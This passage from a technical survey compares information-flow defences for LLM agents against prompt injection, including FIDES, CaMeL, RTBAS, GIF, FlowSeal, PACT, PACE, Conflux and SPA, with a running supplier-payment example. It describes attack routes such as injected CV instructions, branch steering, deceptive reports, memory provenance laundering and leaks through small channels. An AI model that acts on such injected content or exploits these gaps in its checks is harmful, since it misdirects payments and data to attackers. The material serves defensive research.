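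In the simple loop, the confidentiality policy is almost that strict, because every argument inherits the label of the whole context. The compromise matters more in the full version of FIDES, which can store results outside the context and pass them to tools with each result keeping its own label. A secret can then affect which call the agent makes even though every argument is public.

The formal treatment also assumes that the model is deterministic, meaning that every situation has exactly one next step. Models that sample their output break this assumption, so the formal statement does not cover them. Garby and colleagues deal with this by stating their own guarantee in terms of probabilities. The check in step 5 does not depend on the assumption, because its verdict follows from the labels on the actual call.

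### Label creep

Once the agent has read a web page, the simple loop blocks every later payment in the conversation, even to suppliers that the page does not mention. Researchers call this label creep. It also happens in ordinary programs, but a language model makes it worse because any word in the context could affect any word of the output. Small mistakes can trigger it. In one of the FIDES tests, the task named the chat channel to use, but the agent listed all the channels anyway. The list was untrusted, so the agent needlessly tainted its own context.

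The full version of FIDES avoids much of this by keeping untrusted results out of the context. Other researchers keep these results in the context and try to give each output a narrower label, since a response often depends on only a few of its inputs. This requires estimating which inputs influenced the model. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* lists separating the sources inside a model as an unsolved problem. Whether a wrong estimate endangers security depends on how the system uses it.

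### Removing inputs that seem irrelevant

Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024), in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, propose keeping only the labels of influential inputs. Their system first runs the model on the full set of documents C and obtains a response y. It then tries less restrictive labels. For each such label L′, it removes the documents that may not flow to L′ and tests whether the rest predict y almost as well:

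U(y | C) − U(y | C restricted to L′) ≤ λ

U is the negative of perplexity, a standard measure of how poorly a model predicts text, so it measures how well the model predicts y from the documents. The developer will tolerate a loss of λ. If the test succeeds, the system runs the model again on the remaining documents, discards y, and returns the new response with the label L′.

The second run protects the system if it wrongly decides that Larkin's page was unimportant. The new response may be worse, but the page cannot have shaped its content because the model did not read it during that run. Without the notice about late fees, the agent would presumably leave the invoice until the end of the month, as the firm's rule requires.

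This protection is necessary because the estimates can be poor. In a test on pairs of trusted and untrusted news articles, the smaller of two Llama-2 models missed a label that the answer needed in 23% of the cases where it relaxed the label. On an easier test with invented personal records, the method found exactly the right sets of documents for 86% of the questions, while asking the larger model which documents had mattered worked for only 13%. Llama-2 is several generations old, so current models may do better on both tests.

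The guarantee covers the content of the response but not the choice of label. The system reads the page when it decides whether the smaller set of documents is good enough, so the page can still affect whether a payment goes ahead as trusted or fails the policy check. The method therefore does not provide full noninterference.

*RTBAS* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) selects the inputs before the model responds, so the model doesn't need to write a first draft. A screener marks the parts of the conversation that seem relevant to the next step, and the system joins their labels. The system then redacts everything that isn't allowed to flow to the resulting label, and the model uses what is left to choose a tool call. If that call fails the policy check, the system asks the user to confirm it.

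Zhong and colleagues built two screeners. One uses a second language model to identify which parts matter. The other feeds attention scores from a small open model into a trained classifier. These scores indicate how strongly each output word depends on each input word. The classifier was right on 81% of the test data, but security does not depend on its accuracy because of the redaction. If the screener misses a relevant web page, the model works without the page and may fail the task. If it marks an irrelevant page as relevant, the call gets the label U and the user has to answer an unnecessary question. As in the method of Siddiqui and colleagues, an attacker's page may still influence which of these happens, because the screener reads it.

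The confirmations are also a weak point. A user who approves a suspicious call overrides the label, and Zhong and colleagues warn that people who are prompted constantly start approving without thinking.

### Judging influence without removing anything

Štorek, Holzer and colleagues (2026), in *GIF*, measure influence inside the model. A language model converts each token, a word or part of a word, into a list of numbers called an embedding. Their method, Geometric Information Flow, estimates how much the probabilities of the next token shift when the embeddings of a passage change slightly. The result is a quantity of information, which they bound as follows:

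I(U; Y) ≤ ½ log det(I + τM) + o(τ)

U is a random change to the passage's embeddings with variance τ, and Y is the next token. I(U; Y) is their mutual information, which measures how much one can learn about the change from the output. On the right, I is the identity matrix, and the matrix M describes how sensitive the output probabilities are to changes in each direction. The last term is an error that becomes negligible as τ approaches zero.

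In the main example, an agent screens job applications and obeys an instruction hidden in one CV to recommend the candidate at a salary of 200,000 dollars. The method attributes 82 bits of the recommendation to the hidden instruction, 27 to the employer's hiring criteria and 16 to the rest of the text. It can also detect partial attacks. In one AgentDojo run, the agent emailed the attacker's address with the wrong contents, so the benchmark counted the attack as a failure, but the method traced 31% of the information in the address to the injection.

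The bound has a computer-checked proof, but it holds only for very small changes. Replacing "late fee after Friday" with "no late fee before the end of the month" is a large change, so a low score for Larkin's page would not prove that the payment would have been the same without it. The system also estimates influence from random samples, and it can use a small model instead of the one that runs the agent. Replacing a 120-billion-parameter model with a 0.6-billion-parameter one changed the measured detection scores by less than one percentage point. This is encouraging, but when the small model is used, the proof applies to that model and not to the agent.

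After scoring the passages, the system either applies a threshold or shows the highest-scoring passages to another language model, which allows or denies the call. The system does not remove the low-scoring passages. If the measurement misses an influence, or the second model misjudges it, the call goes through, so the method offers no guarantee when an estimate is wrong. It is better understood as a way to detect forbidden flows with less reading. On two prompt-injection benchmarks, a judge model that saw only the top passage used 63–73% fewer tokens than one that read the whole run, with similar or better accuracy.

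Štorek and colleagues also found that attention scores, which one of the RTBAS screeners uses, were a much weaker guide than their own measure in most tests. A poor guide wastes the user's time or spoils the task in RTBAS, but it would let some attacks through in a system that relies on the scores to catch them.

*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) describes FlowSeal, which returns to conservative labels and decides whether to release a message when the agent tries to send it. FlowSeal covers only confidentiality. Once the agent has read a protected record, FlowSeal assumes that everything the agent writes may derive from it. Labels alone would then block every message to an outsider whom the record's owner has not authorised, so unless the outsider is on a blacklist, FlowSeal gives the message and the relevant records to a separate language model, which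 returns SAFE or BLOCKED. This checker does not see the conversation, so an attacker has less opportunity to mislead it.

Shim and colleagues prove that nothing derived from a protected record can reach an unauthorised outsider "unless" the checker wrongly answers SAFE. The guarantee therefore fails whenever the checker makes that mistake. They tested how much depends on it with an attack that asks the agent to fill in its part of a shared document:

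| Checker | Sensitive items leaked | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Working normally | 0.5% | 72.4% |
| Always answers BLOCKED | 1.3% | 0% |
| Always answers SAFE | 24.9% | 79.4% |

In this setup all recipients were unknown and the owners ignored requests for permission, so the labels alone would have made the agent useless. Without FlowSeal, the same attack obtained 52.2% of the sensitive items, so the rest of the system roughly halves the leakage even when the checker approves everything. The checker's decisions prevent most of the remaining leakage. The 1.3% in the second row is odd, since a checker that blocks everything should leak nothing. Either some disclosures bypassed the checker or the measurement has errors of about that size. If the cause is measurement error, the 0.5% in the first row is not meaningfully different from zero.

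Across all attacks in the main tests, FlowSeal leaked at most 3.3% of the sensitive items. According to Shim and colleagues, the checker mostly fails on paraphrases. It also judges each message separately, and they note that an attacker could ask for a secret in several pieces that each look harmless.

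## View two: keep untrusted data away from the planner

The simple label loop blocks a payment because the model that proposed it had a web page in its context. Another way to protect the payment is to keep the page out of that context. If the component that chooses tool calls never reads untrusted text, that text cannot change which calls it chooses, regardless of the attacker's skill or the model's vulnerability to prompt injection.

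The label loop stopped the harmless agent, which looks up Larkin's terms for its records and pays on arrival regardless. If the program instead saves the page in a file and tells the model only that the search succeeded, the model chooses the payment from the owner's request and the bookkeeper's email, so the call is trusted and goes through. The agent also can no longer produce run A, in which the late-fee notice brought the payment forward, because the model never sees the notice.

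In this design, the planner, which chooses the tool calls, works only from trusted inputs. Two runs with the same trusted inputs therefore have the same plan, or the same probability of each plan if the model samples its output. A designer can confirm this by checking what reaches the planner, without observing any runs. If the payment's arguments also come from trusted sources, the payments match too, as noninterference requires.

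Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, generalize this into the principle that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger a consequential action. They doubt that general-purpose agents built on current language models can offer reliable guarantees. They prefer to limit what an agent can do, in return for protection that does not depend on the model's judgement.

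### Two models and a controller

*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to a 2003 technique for operating systems. In that technique, a privileged process keeps the sensitive powers, and the processes that deal with outsiders can use those powers only through a narrow interface. *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) applied the same separation to language models.

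In this dual-model pattern, the planner receives the user's request and can call tools. A second, quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools, and Willison assumes it could be compromised at any moment. A controller, which is ordinary software, executes the planner's tool calls and passes data between the two models.

When the planner requests the latest email, the controller stores it as $VAR1 and gives the planner only that name. The planner then requests a summary of $VAR1. The controller sends the email's text to the quarantined model and stores the answer as $VAR2, which the planner has the controller show to the user. The planner must not see the summary either, because the email could make the quarantined model write a new injection into the summary. Willison allowed one exception for answers from a fixed set of categories, which the controller can verify before passing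 them on.

Willison called this solution "pretty bad". It is complicated to build, and a single mistake that lets untrusted text reach the planner undoes the protection. It also relies on the user's input being safe, so it fails if an attacker tricks the user into pasting in malicious text.

### From a list of calls to a program

Willison's planner can choose its calls one at a time, whereas in a plan-then-execute design the planner commits to the whole list of calls before the agent reads anything untrusted. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an assistant to send today's schedule to their boss, John Doe. The plan has two calls, one to read the calendar and one to email John Doe. An injection in a calendar entry cannot add a third call or change the recipient, but it can change the body of the email.

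CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, replaces the list with a program. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes its division of labour. The planner translates the user's request into restricted Python code. An interpreter runs this code and makes the tool calls. The quarantined model extracts values from untrusted text, such as an address from an email, and the interpreter stores them in variables. For the schedule task, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues sketch a program along these lines:

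```
entries = read_calendar("today")
message = ask_quarantined("Set this out as a schedule", entries)
send_email(to="John Doe", body=message)
```

The planner finishes before any of these variables has a value. CaMeL also tags each value with its origin and permitted readers, to guard against attacks that corrupt the data passing through the program without changing the program itself.

Programs for simple tasks are short. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) measured an average of 52 lines and about five tool calls on AgentDojo. But unlike a list, a program can contain loops and conditions, so the planner can prepare for several situations.

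*SPA* restricts the planner further. The planner gets one attempt per request, in a language with only six kinds of step, and the system checks the whole plan before executing any of it. If the check or a later step fails, the system stops without telling the planner why. The planner therefore can't keep revising an unsafe plan until it passes the check, or use tool results to write a second plan.

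### Summarising three emails

FIDES is an intermediate design. Its planner chooses one call at a time, as in an ordinary agent loop, but the program hides any result that would raise the context's label. It can hide individual fields, so if an email's sender address is trusted and its body is not, the planner receives the address and a variable name in place of the body.

Costa and colleagues illustrate this with a request to summarise the top three emails and send the summary to someone as a Slack message:

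| Call by the planner | What the program does | What the planner learns |
|---|---|---|
| read_emails(number=3) | Fetches the emails and stores them | The name #read_emails_0 |
| query_llm("Summarize...", #read_emails_0) | Gives the emails to the quarantined model and stores its answer | The name #query_llm_0 |
| send_message(to=user, message=#query_llm_0) | Replaces the name with the summary and sends it | That the message went out |

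An ordinary agent needs only two calls because the planner writes the summary itself. But the planner then has three untrusted emails in its context when it decides whether to send a message, and to whom. In the version with variables, the planner makes both decisions without seeing the emails. The message argument is still untrusted, so the policy for send_message has to require a trusted recipient but accept an untrusted message.

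Costa and colleagues also tested the separation without any policy checks. With the older model GPT-4o, 152 AgentDojo attacks succeeded against an ordinary planner. None succeeded against a planner that could pass variables to tools but not read them. Twenty-one succeeded against FIDES, because its planner may open a variable and read the full text, and no policy in this test blocked the calls that followed.

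The zero depends on what counts as a successful attack. AgentDojo's own scoring gave 12 successes against the strict planner, but Costa and colleagues excluded all of them after inspection. Their exclusions across all tests include attacks that change the text of a message without changing any tool call. This is reasonable for testing whether an attacker can hijack the agent, but a user who receives a false summary may not care about the distinction. One of the three emails could contain an instruction for the quarantined model to return an empty summary. A stricter policy that required message text to be trusted would block all such summaries, including accurate ones.

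### Tasks that depend on what the agent reads

Some tasks are impossible for a planner that reads nothing. Costa and colleagues define the boundary by asking whether a single sequence of calls would work in every situation. Let D be the set of possible states of the agent's data, such as all the mailboxes a user might have. For each state d, let A(d) be the set of action sequences, made up of tool calls and a final response, that complete the task. The task is data-independent if

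⋂_{d ∈ D} A(d) ≠ ∅

and data-dependent otherwise. The formula means that at least one sequence belongs to every A(d). The summary task is data-independent, provided that a call that passes a variable counts as the same call whatever the variable contains.

A user might tell an agent, "If an email asks for a meeting, book it." In one mailbox, Alice asks to meet on Friday at 3pm, so every correct sequence of calls includes a call to the calendar. In another, nobody asks for a meeting, so no correct sequence includes that call. No sequence is correct for both mailboxes, so any fixed list of calls will either miss Alice's meeting or book one that nobody requested.

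By this definition, Costa and colleagues classed 5% of AgentDojo's office tasks and 10% of its travel tasks as data-dependent, but 44% of its banking tasks and 43% of its Slack tasks. A fixed plan therefore gives up much more in some jobs than in others, and banking, where mistakes are expensive, is among the most affected.

A program with a condition can handle the meeting request, because the planner can write both branches in advance:

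```
emails = read_emails(3)
if LLM("Does anyone ask for a meeting?", emails):
    set_event(LLM("Extract the details", emails))
```

This works because the user's request already specifies what to do in either case. It doesn't work for "complete the tasks due today in my to-do app", because the planner cannot get the steps without reading untrusted content. Foerster and colleagues regard such tasks as a fundamental limit of the dual-model pattern. If the planner wrote a loop that had the quarantined model choose a tool for each item, whoever wrote the list would be choosing the agent's actions, which the separation was meant to prevent.

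One solution is to ask the user to vouch for the content. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) adds this option to FIDES. When the planner needs to read a variable, it can ask the user to endorse the contents. If the user does, they enter the context as trusted. For an email with ten to-do items, the user answers one question instead of approving each of ten calls, as the ordinary approach would require. The protection then depends on the user noticing any injection in the email.

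### Answers in a fixed format

Another compromise is to let the planner learn a small amount about the untrusted text. For the meeting request, FIDES would make these calls:

1. read_emails(number=3) stores the emails.
2. query_llm asks whether they contain a meeting request and allows only yes or no as an answer.
3. inspect reveals that answer to the planner.
4. If the answer is yes, a second query_llm extracts the date, time and participants into another variable.
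5. set_event passes that variable to the calendar.

The program enforces the format while the quarantined model is writing, so the model cannot return a sentence even if an injection has taken it over. Strictly speaking, step 5 still breaks the rule that consequential calls must depend only on trusted inputs, because the planner has seen an answer derived from untrusted emails. Costa and colleagues therefore relax the rule. They add the type of an answer to its label and order the types by how much information they can carry:

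bool ⊑ enum["a", "b", "c"] ⊑ string

Here bool is a yes or no, enum is a choice from a fixed list and string is free text. A policy can then accept an untrusted yes or no while rejecting untrusted text. An answer with n possible values carries at most log₂ n bits:

| Format of the answer | Maximum information |
|---|---|
| Yes or no | 1 bit |
| One of three options | about 1.6 bits |
| Whole number from 0 to 10 | about 3.5 bits |
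| Free text | no fixed limit |

*L3M* (2026) applies the same bound to an agent that sorts bug reports. A temporary second agent, with no access to the first agent's files or the network, reads each report and returns one of three fixed words. The system then discards the temporary agent. A malicious report can take over this agent, but it can only change which word comes back. The limit of 1.6 bits per report holds only if the timing of the answer and any failures reveal nothing more.

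The limit also applies to each answer separately, so twenty yes-or-no answers can together carry 20 bits, enough to pick one of about a million combinations. The type label in FIDES doesn't record this total, because the join of two bool labels is still bool. Jacob and colleagues keep lists of answers short for a similar reason.

Jacob and colleagues also allow whole numbers and decimals, arguing that a number cannot express an instruction. This differs from the argument about capacity, because a number of unlimited length can carry as much information as text. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) is stricter, requiring a minimum and a maximum for every number. If no fixed format works, for instance because the agent needs a person's name, the user sees the question, the untrusted content and the proposed answer, and can approve, edit or reject the answer.

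Even a small-capacity channel can have a large effect. Suppose the firm's planner asks the quarantined model whether Larkin charges a late fee before the end of the month, and pays today if the answer is yes. A forged page controls only one bit, but that bit determines when the firm pays. The page cannot redirect the money or change the amount, which is an improvement, but the plan still breaks the rule that web content must not influence payments. *SPA* would enforce that rule by giving every step inside a branch the label of the branch's condition. If the pay tool required trusted input, *SPA* would reject the plan before it ran, and the firm would lose the benefit of checking the terms.

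In *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (2026), Garby, Gordon and Sands object that such exceptions are hard to audit. When a policy lets a yes-or-no answer through, nobody can tell from that run whether it was the harmless answer the designer intended or a leak. They also note that Costa and colleagues did not use the exception in their evaluation. Costa and colleagues had found it unnecessary for most AgentDojo tasks, so their results don't show how well it works.

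### Three agents with fixed-format answers

Jacob and colleagues provide better evidence on this point. They built three agents for tasks in which the planner has to act on untrusted content:

| Agent | What the planner learns | Successful attacks without the separation |
|---|---|---|
| Online shopper | Two scores from 0 to 10 for each review: how favourable and how relevant it is | 31.7% |
| Meeting scheduler | A list of time slots that the other person suggests | 63.0% |
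| Bug fixer | The type of bug, and the files and line numbers that look suspicious | 98.9% |

With the separation, no attack succeeded against any of the three agents. The first two agents used GPT-4o. The bug fixer used the newer GPT-5.2 but still followed nearly every injection when it could read the reports. The injection politely asked for an extra empty-looking file, so the model may have had little reason to refuse.

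The shopper and the scheduler completed about as many tasks as before. The bug fixer's success rate fell from 68.3% to 45.0%, probably because a description in ordinary language often explains a bug better than line numbers do. Finding a good format for the bug fixer also took a lot of trial and error, and a firm with many different tasks would have to repeat that work for each one.

The attacks in these tests all tried to make the planner obey a command. Jacob and colleagues accept that their method does not prevent deception, which they treat as a separate problem. A dishonest bug report could direct the agent to the wrong file. In their design, a quarantined model that has read the report also picks the best of three repair plans, so the report could make it pick the worst. The shopper is better protected because the program takes the median of the scores. One false review barely moves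 the median, but a shop that buys enough fake reviews can still shift it.

### Surprises and false content

*Twin Agent* (2026) points out that a plan made in advance also can't use information revealed during execution unless the system allows replanning or some restricted feedback. If Larkin's website asks for a login, an ordinary agent can look for the terms elsewhere, but a fixed plan works only if the planner anticipated this.

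Foerster and colleagues tested how well planning ahead works for agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. Their planner never sees the screen. It writes the entire program in advance, including what to do if a browser is already open or a cookie banner appears. These programs averaged 213 lines, 41 tool calls and 40 branches, and about half of the steps were fallbacks that did not run in a given attempt. The agents kept up to 57% of the performance of leading unprotected models.

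The loss may shrink as models improve. On a set of 60 tasks, replacing the model that read the screen changed the share of tasks solved within five attempts by at most 3.3 percentage points. The choice of planner mattered more, and weaker planners often left out fallbacks. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) also predicts that the loss from using CaMeL will shrink as models get better at planning and writing code. But better planning doesn't help when the steps are in the untrusted data.

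More branches also give an attacker more ways to misdirect the program. The attacker cannot add a branch, but may be able to mislead the quarantined model about which existing one applies. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and Shumailov, 2026) shows that this is a serious weakness on live web pages, where plans have to branch on what the page contains.

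An attacker can do harm even when the plan has no branches. *SPA* describes a user who asks an agent to pay an invoice that contains an attacker's account number. The planner correctly plans to read the invoice, extract the account number and make the payment. The quarantined model extracts the number accurately, and the money goes to the attacker. Keeping the invoice away from the planner does not help, because the attacker has not hijacked a tool call. To stop this payment, the system has to check where the account number came from.

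## View three: tag each value with its origin and permitted uses

A system can stop the payment to the attacker's account if it has a record that the account number came from the invoice. CaMeL and related designs attach such a record, called a tag, to each value that passes through the agent's program. Tags also let the system relax its rules for values that can do less harm. For example, it can be less strict about a payment's memo line than about its account number, because the account number determines who gets the money, while the memo line can at worst put misleading words on a bank statement.

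### One call, several arguments

Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security*, illustrate the need for separate rules with a request to summarise a web page and email the summary to the user's boss. The page has to determine the body of the email, because that is the task, but it must not determine the recipient. The agent might make either of these calls:

| | Origin of the recipient | Origin of the body |
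|---|---|---|
| Harmless call | The user | The web page |
| Attack | The web page | The web page |

A monitor with one trust requirement for the whole call must either reject every call with an untrusted argument, which blocks the summary, or accept such calls, which lets the page redirect the email. A monitor that requires a trusted recipient but accepts any body allows the summary and prevents the redirect.

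Permission to call a tool is even coarser. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes access control as a gate that only allows or denies an agent's use of a resource, so an agent permitted to pay can pay anyone. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of methods for tracing what agents do, points out that a legitimate tool can become unsafe when its parameters come from an untrusted source.

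Kolluri and colleagues note that a single label for the whole context quickly becomes too restrictive. This label creep is why the simple label loop blocks later payments. CaMeL avoids it by passing values between tools in variables, each with its own tag. If the model retypes a value instead, the system has to work out its origin some other way.

### What a tag holds and how a tool checks it

A CaMeL tag records a value's sources and its permitted readers. *CaMeLoT* explains that values from the user count as trusted, while values from tools may be trusted, untrusted, or trusted only under conditions that the system must check during the run.

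PACT, the system that Fan and colleagues built, uses a tag with three parts:

π(v) = ⟨O(v), τ(v), B(v)⟩

Each value v carries a set O(v) of the sources that contributed to it, a trust level τ(v), and a list B(v) of obligations that someone must settle before the agent uses it. When the agent combines two values, the result keeps all the sources and obligations of both and takes the lower trust level. Ordinary processing therefore cannot raise a value's trust level or remove any of its sources.

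The permitted uses depend on the tag and on a rule for each argument of the tool. In PACT, that rule gives the argument a role, such as destination, command, credential or content. It also sets a minimum trust level τ_min, a set F of forbidden sources and a set R of required obligations. Just before the tool runs, the monitor checks every argument:

τ(v) ≥ τ_min, O(v) ∩ F = ∅, B(v) ∪ R ⊆ settled obligations

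If any argument fails, the monitor blocks the call. The developer can allow a trusted procedure, such as a phone call to a supplier about a new account number, to issue a certificate for a value that fails. The certificate covers only the failed condition and the named roles, and the value keeps its original sources.

### The payment, argument by argument

Suppose the firm keeps its suppliers' account numbers in an address book that only the owner can edit. Its policy for payments could be:

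```
pay(account, amount, memo):
    account: only from the address book
    amount:  only from the owner or the bookkeeper
    memo:    from anywhere, if the payee may read it
```

The monitor would treat these two calls differently:

| Argument | Call that passes | Call that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Account | 7731, from the address book | 0098, from the supplier's page |
| Amount | $420, from the bookkeeper's email | $420, from the bookkeeper's email |
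| Memo | "Late fee on invoices unpaid after Friday", from the supplier's page | The same |

The simple label loop would block both calls, and a general permission to pay would allow both. The rule for the memo also protects secrets. If the agent wrote the firm's balance in the memo, the call would fail because Larkin is not a permitted reader of the balance.

The call that passes could still be the payment in run A, which the agent made early because of the late-fee notice. Every argument has an acceptable origin, but untrusted data can influence which trusted value the agent selects. Per-argument rules don't protect against this influence. Fan and colleagues exclude it from their guarantee. They also exclude harmful text in an argument that may contain anything, such as a false statement in the memo.

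### Rules per argument in tests

Fan and colleagues first tested PACT on 17 cases with correct tags supplied in advance, and it made no mistakes. A version of CaMeL blocked six harmless actions, while a version of FIDES blocked three and missed five attacks. Both versions were simplified reconstructions that checked each call as a whole. The actual FIDES can require a trusted recipient while accepting an untrusted message, and CaMeL's policies can examine individual arguments. The test therefore supports having separate rules for each argument more than it supports choosing PACT over the other two systems.

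In a second test, on AgentDojo, PACT had to assign the roles and origins itself. With the three strongest models, it completed 38.1–46.4% of the tasks, compared with 28.9–30.9% for CaMeL and 46.4–59.8% for an undefended agent. None of the 27 attacks succeeded against PACT on these models, but only one to three succeeded without any defence, so this test is much better evidence about task completion than about security.

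The arguments' roles matter as well as the separate checks. When Fan and colleagues required every argument to be as trusted as the user's own words, the agent completed 14.4% of tasks, compared with 18.6% under PACT. When PACT did not track sources across several steps, it stopped 80% of the attacks in a controlled test instead of all of them, because untrusted text could pass through an intermediate tool and lose the record of its source.

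### PACE: check the call against the user's request

Even if each argument has a good origin, the user may not have asked for a payment. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, therefore combine a record of origins with permissions derived from the request. PACE handles each call in four steps:

1. It freezes the arguments, looks up the origin of each one and adds the call to a graph of how data has moved through the run.
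2. It searches the graph for a path from an untrusted or protected source to an unsafe effect. If it finds one, it chooses the cheapest available way to cut the path, which usually means blocking the call.
3. It checks the call's effects against a capability, a permission limited by purpose, resource, arguments, budget and expiry. Ordinary code derives the capability from the user's request alone, so nothing the model writes can widen it.
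4. It carries out the decision and records the outcome for use in later checks.

The request to pay Larkin by the end of the month might produce a permission for one payment to Larkin's known account, expiring on that date. A payment to account 0098 would then fail step 3, but Run A would probably pass. PACE also leaves control dependencies out of the paths it tries to cut, so it would not detect that the late-fee notice prompted the payment.

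Li and colleagues tested PACE on eight benchmarks with three models. It had the lowest attack success rate of all the defences in 62 of 79 comparisons and tied for the lowest in 14 more. On AgentDojo, the most effective type of attack succeeded in 48%, 99.8% and 100% of runs against the three undefended models, but in 0%, 5.1% and 8.1% with PACE. Across the full benchmarks, PACE lowered the share of tasks completed by at most three percentage points.

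These results come mainly from the permissions and not from tracing origins. In a smaller set of AgentDojo cases, Li and colleagues switched the two checks on separately:

| Checks in use | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.4% | 76.8% |
| Paths only | 0% | 13.6% |
| Permissions only | 0% | 64.6% |

The path check treats everything a tool returns as untrusted, including the bookkeeper's email, which is probably why it prevents most legitimate work. If the permission check approves a call that the path check blocked, the version of PACE in the main tests can restore it. This keeps the agent useful, but the formal guarantee about paths does not cover restored calls. Li and colleagues prove that guarantee for a stricter version, which they did not test. They also say that neither version achieves noninterference.

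The drop in task completion is not always small, either. On a subset of another benchmark, AgentDyn, the complete system reduced the share of completed tasks from 66.7% to 33.3%.

### Conflux: check everyone who influenced the action

PACE takes its permissions from one request. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Conflux*, instead ask who influenced the action. They record principals, meaning the users and other agents who wrote the information that the agent used. The system permits an action a in a run e only if

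∀ u ∈ DC(e, a): P(u, a)

DC(e, a) is the set of principals whose information reached action a, and P(u, a) means that the organisation's existing access-control system allows u to perform a. The organisation does not need to write separate labels. If the system cannot identify who wrote a piece of information, it refuses the action.

In one example, Ava asks an agent to update a customer record with the status given in Ben's report. Both people influence the update, so both need permission to make it. If Ava asks the agent to create a calendar event and an outsider's document also influences the agent, the system refuses because the outsider has no permission to create events, so it doesn't need to detect an injection.

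Buckley and Schroeder de Witt also show why the system needs a record of authorship. Suppose an authorised colleague and an attacker could write identical documents. A deterministic defence that examines only the text and the user's request must treat both alike, so it will either let the attacker through or refuse the colleague.

Like the simple label loop, Conflux would block both run A and the harmless agent that ignores the terms, because whoever wrote Larkin's page has no permission to spend the firm's money. Reading text from more people can only reduce what the agent may do. Here too, the agent can avoid the problem by paying before it reads the page, unless the payment needs information from the page.

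The main result is a theorem that no action goes ahead unless every principal who influenced it has permission. It has five assumptions:

- The system checks every action that has an external effect.
- Its record includes every input that influenced the model or the action.
- The software applies the rule correctly.
- It checks current permissions again when it executes the action, and executes exactly what it approved.
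- The set of principals is known and not empty.

The complete record is the hardest to achieve, because it must include everything that influenced the choice of tool. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt describe an attacker who controls a gateway between the agent and its sources. The attacker lets through a genuine message from one colleague and withholds a conflicting message sent by another. The record names the first colleague but not the attacker, so the theorem does not apply.

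The precision of the record also affects how much work the agent can do. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt compared three rules on symbolic cases that did not involve a language model:

| Whose permission the rule checks | Safe tasks refused | Vulnerable cases that went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The person who made the request | 0 of 208 | 48 of 48 |
| Everyone who might have contributed | 35 of 208 | 0 of 48 |
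| Everyone who did contribute | 0 of 208 | 0 of 48 |

The last row assumes an exact record, which is hard for real agents to keep. The only available AgentDojo runs involved reading data, so nobody has shown how well Conflux protects consequential actions in practice.

### Where tags get lost

Conflux requires a new document to inherit the authors listed on all its sources. Otherwise Ava could copy an attacker's text into a document under her own name, and the record would no longer show the attacker. Agents can lose the origin of text in the same way when they write to memory. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) describes how outside text comes to look like the user's history or a confirmed procedure. For example, an agent that reads "our new account is 0098" might store "the firm pays Larkin at account 0098". A search of the memory for injected commands would not find this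 entry.

A trusted tool can also hide where a claim came from. In *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026), an attacker tried to convince a coding assistant that its project had moved to the MongoDB database. The memory system resisted the claim when it came from the web. When the same claim came through a trusted tool, the attack always succeeded if the claim inherited the tool's trust and never succeeded if it kept its true origin. But the assistant also rejected a genuine correction from a source with low trust.

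Labels can also disappear when the language model paraphrases or combines its inputs, as *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) notes. *Kairos* (2026) works out origins afterwards by comparing what the agent sends with a record of what it has read, which assumes that a hijacked agent does not disguise the values. For storage, *Kairos* is more cautious, and any location the agent writes to inherits the labels of everything the agent has read so far.

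Values can also lose their tags when one agent sends them to another. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* presents a version of CaMeL that passes the tags along with the values, so each agent can enforce the same policy. Its evaluation used a trivial policy, so it did not test this protection. For tools that nobody has labeled, *APPA* (2026) keeps the known part of the label and a list of unresolved sources. It approves a call only if the call would still pass once someone supplied the missing labels.

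The system must also keep labels after a session ends. The FIDES loop labels whatever the agent writes to storage, but later sessions can use the label only if the system saves it with the data. According to *MemLineage* (2026), FIDES erases its labels when a planner run ends. In a test by Cai and colleagues, one session stored a financial forecast and a later session put it in a report, and FIDES could not connect the two steps.

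Saving one label for a whole session would be safe, but label creep would then extend to every memory from that session. *AgentKernel* (2026) instead labels each memory individually and accepts that an attacker may be able to obscure which source a memory came from. It relies on separate limits on the agent's actions to contain the damage.

### SPA: carry the label into the next request

*SPA* offers a more complete solution for agents that plan before they read. Suppose a user asks the agent on Monday to fetch an invoice from Acme and keep the details. The invoice contains an attacker's account number. On Tuesday, the user asks the agent to pay the invoice they discussed on Monday.

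After Monday's request, the system stores the invoice details, their label and a description of them. The planner wrote this description before the agent fetched the invoice, so the attacker could not put an instruction in it. On Tuesday the planner receives the description but not the details, and the description is enough to choose the right invoice. The plan then retrieves the details, which keep Monday's label. The account number is therefore still untrusted, and the system rejects a plan that would pass it to a payment tool requiring trusted input.

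The researchers tested the system on AgentDojo and on a version that splits each of its 97 tasks into several requests:

| Test | Label checks | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One request | Off | 0.4% | 53.0% |
| One request | On | 0.0% | 29.0% |
| Several requests | Off | 0.3% | 62.5% |
| Several requests | On | 0.2% | 35.3% |

With the checks on, the agent retrieved the right stored result in 89.9% of the cases where an earlier request had saved one. If failures to save count as misses, the figure is 73.4%. Labels can therefore persist between requests without preventing the agent from reusing its work.

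The tests provide much less evidence that the labels stop delayed attacks. Few attacks succeeded even without the checks, because the planner never read the untrusted text. The injected instructions also targeted single requests, so they only weakly tested attacks that stay in memory until a later request. The 0.2% includes two runs in which the system had already rejected the plan.

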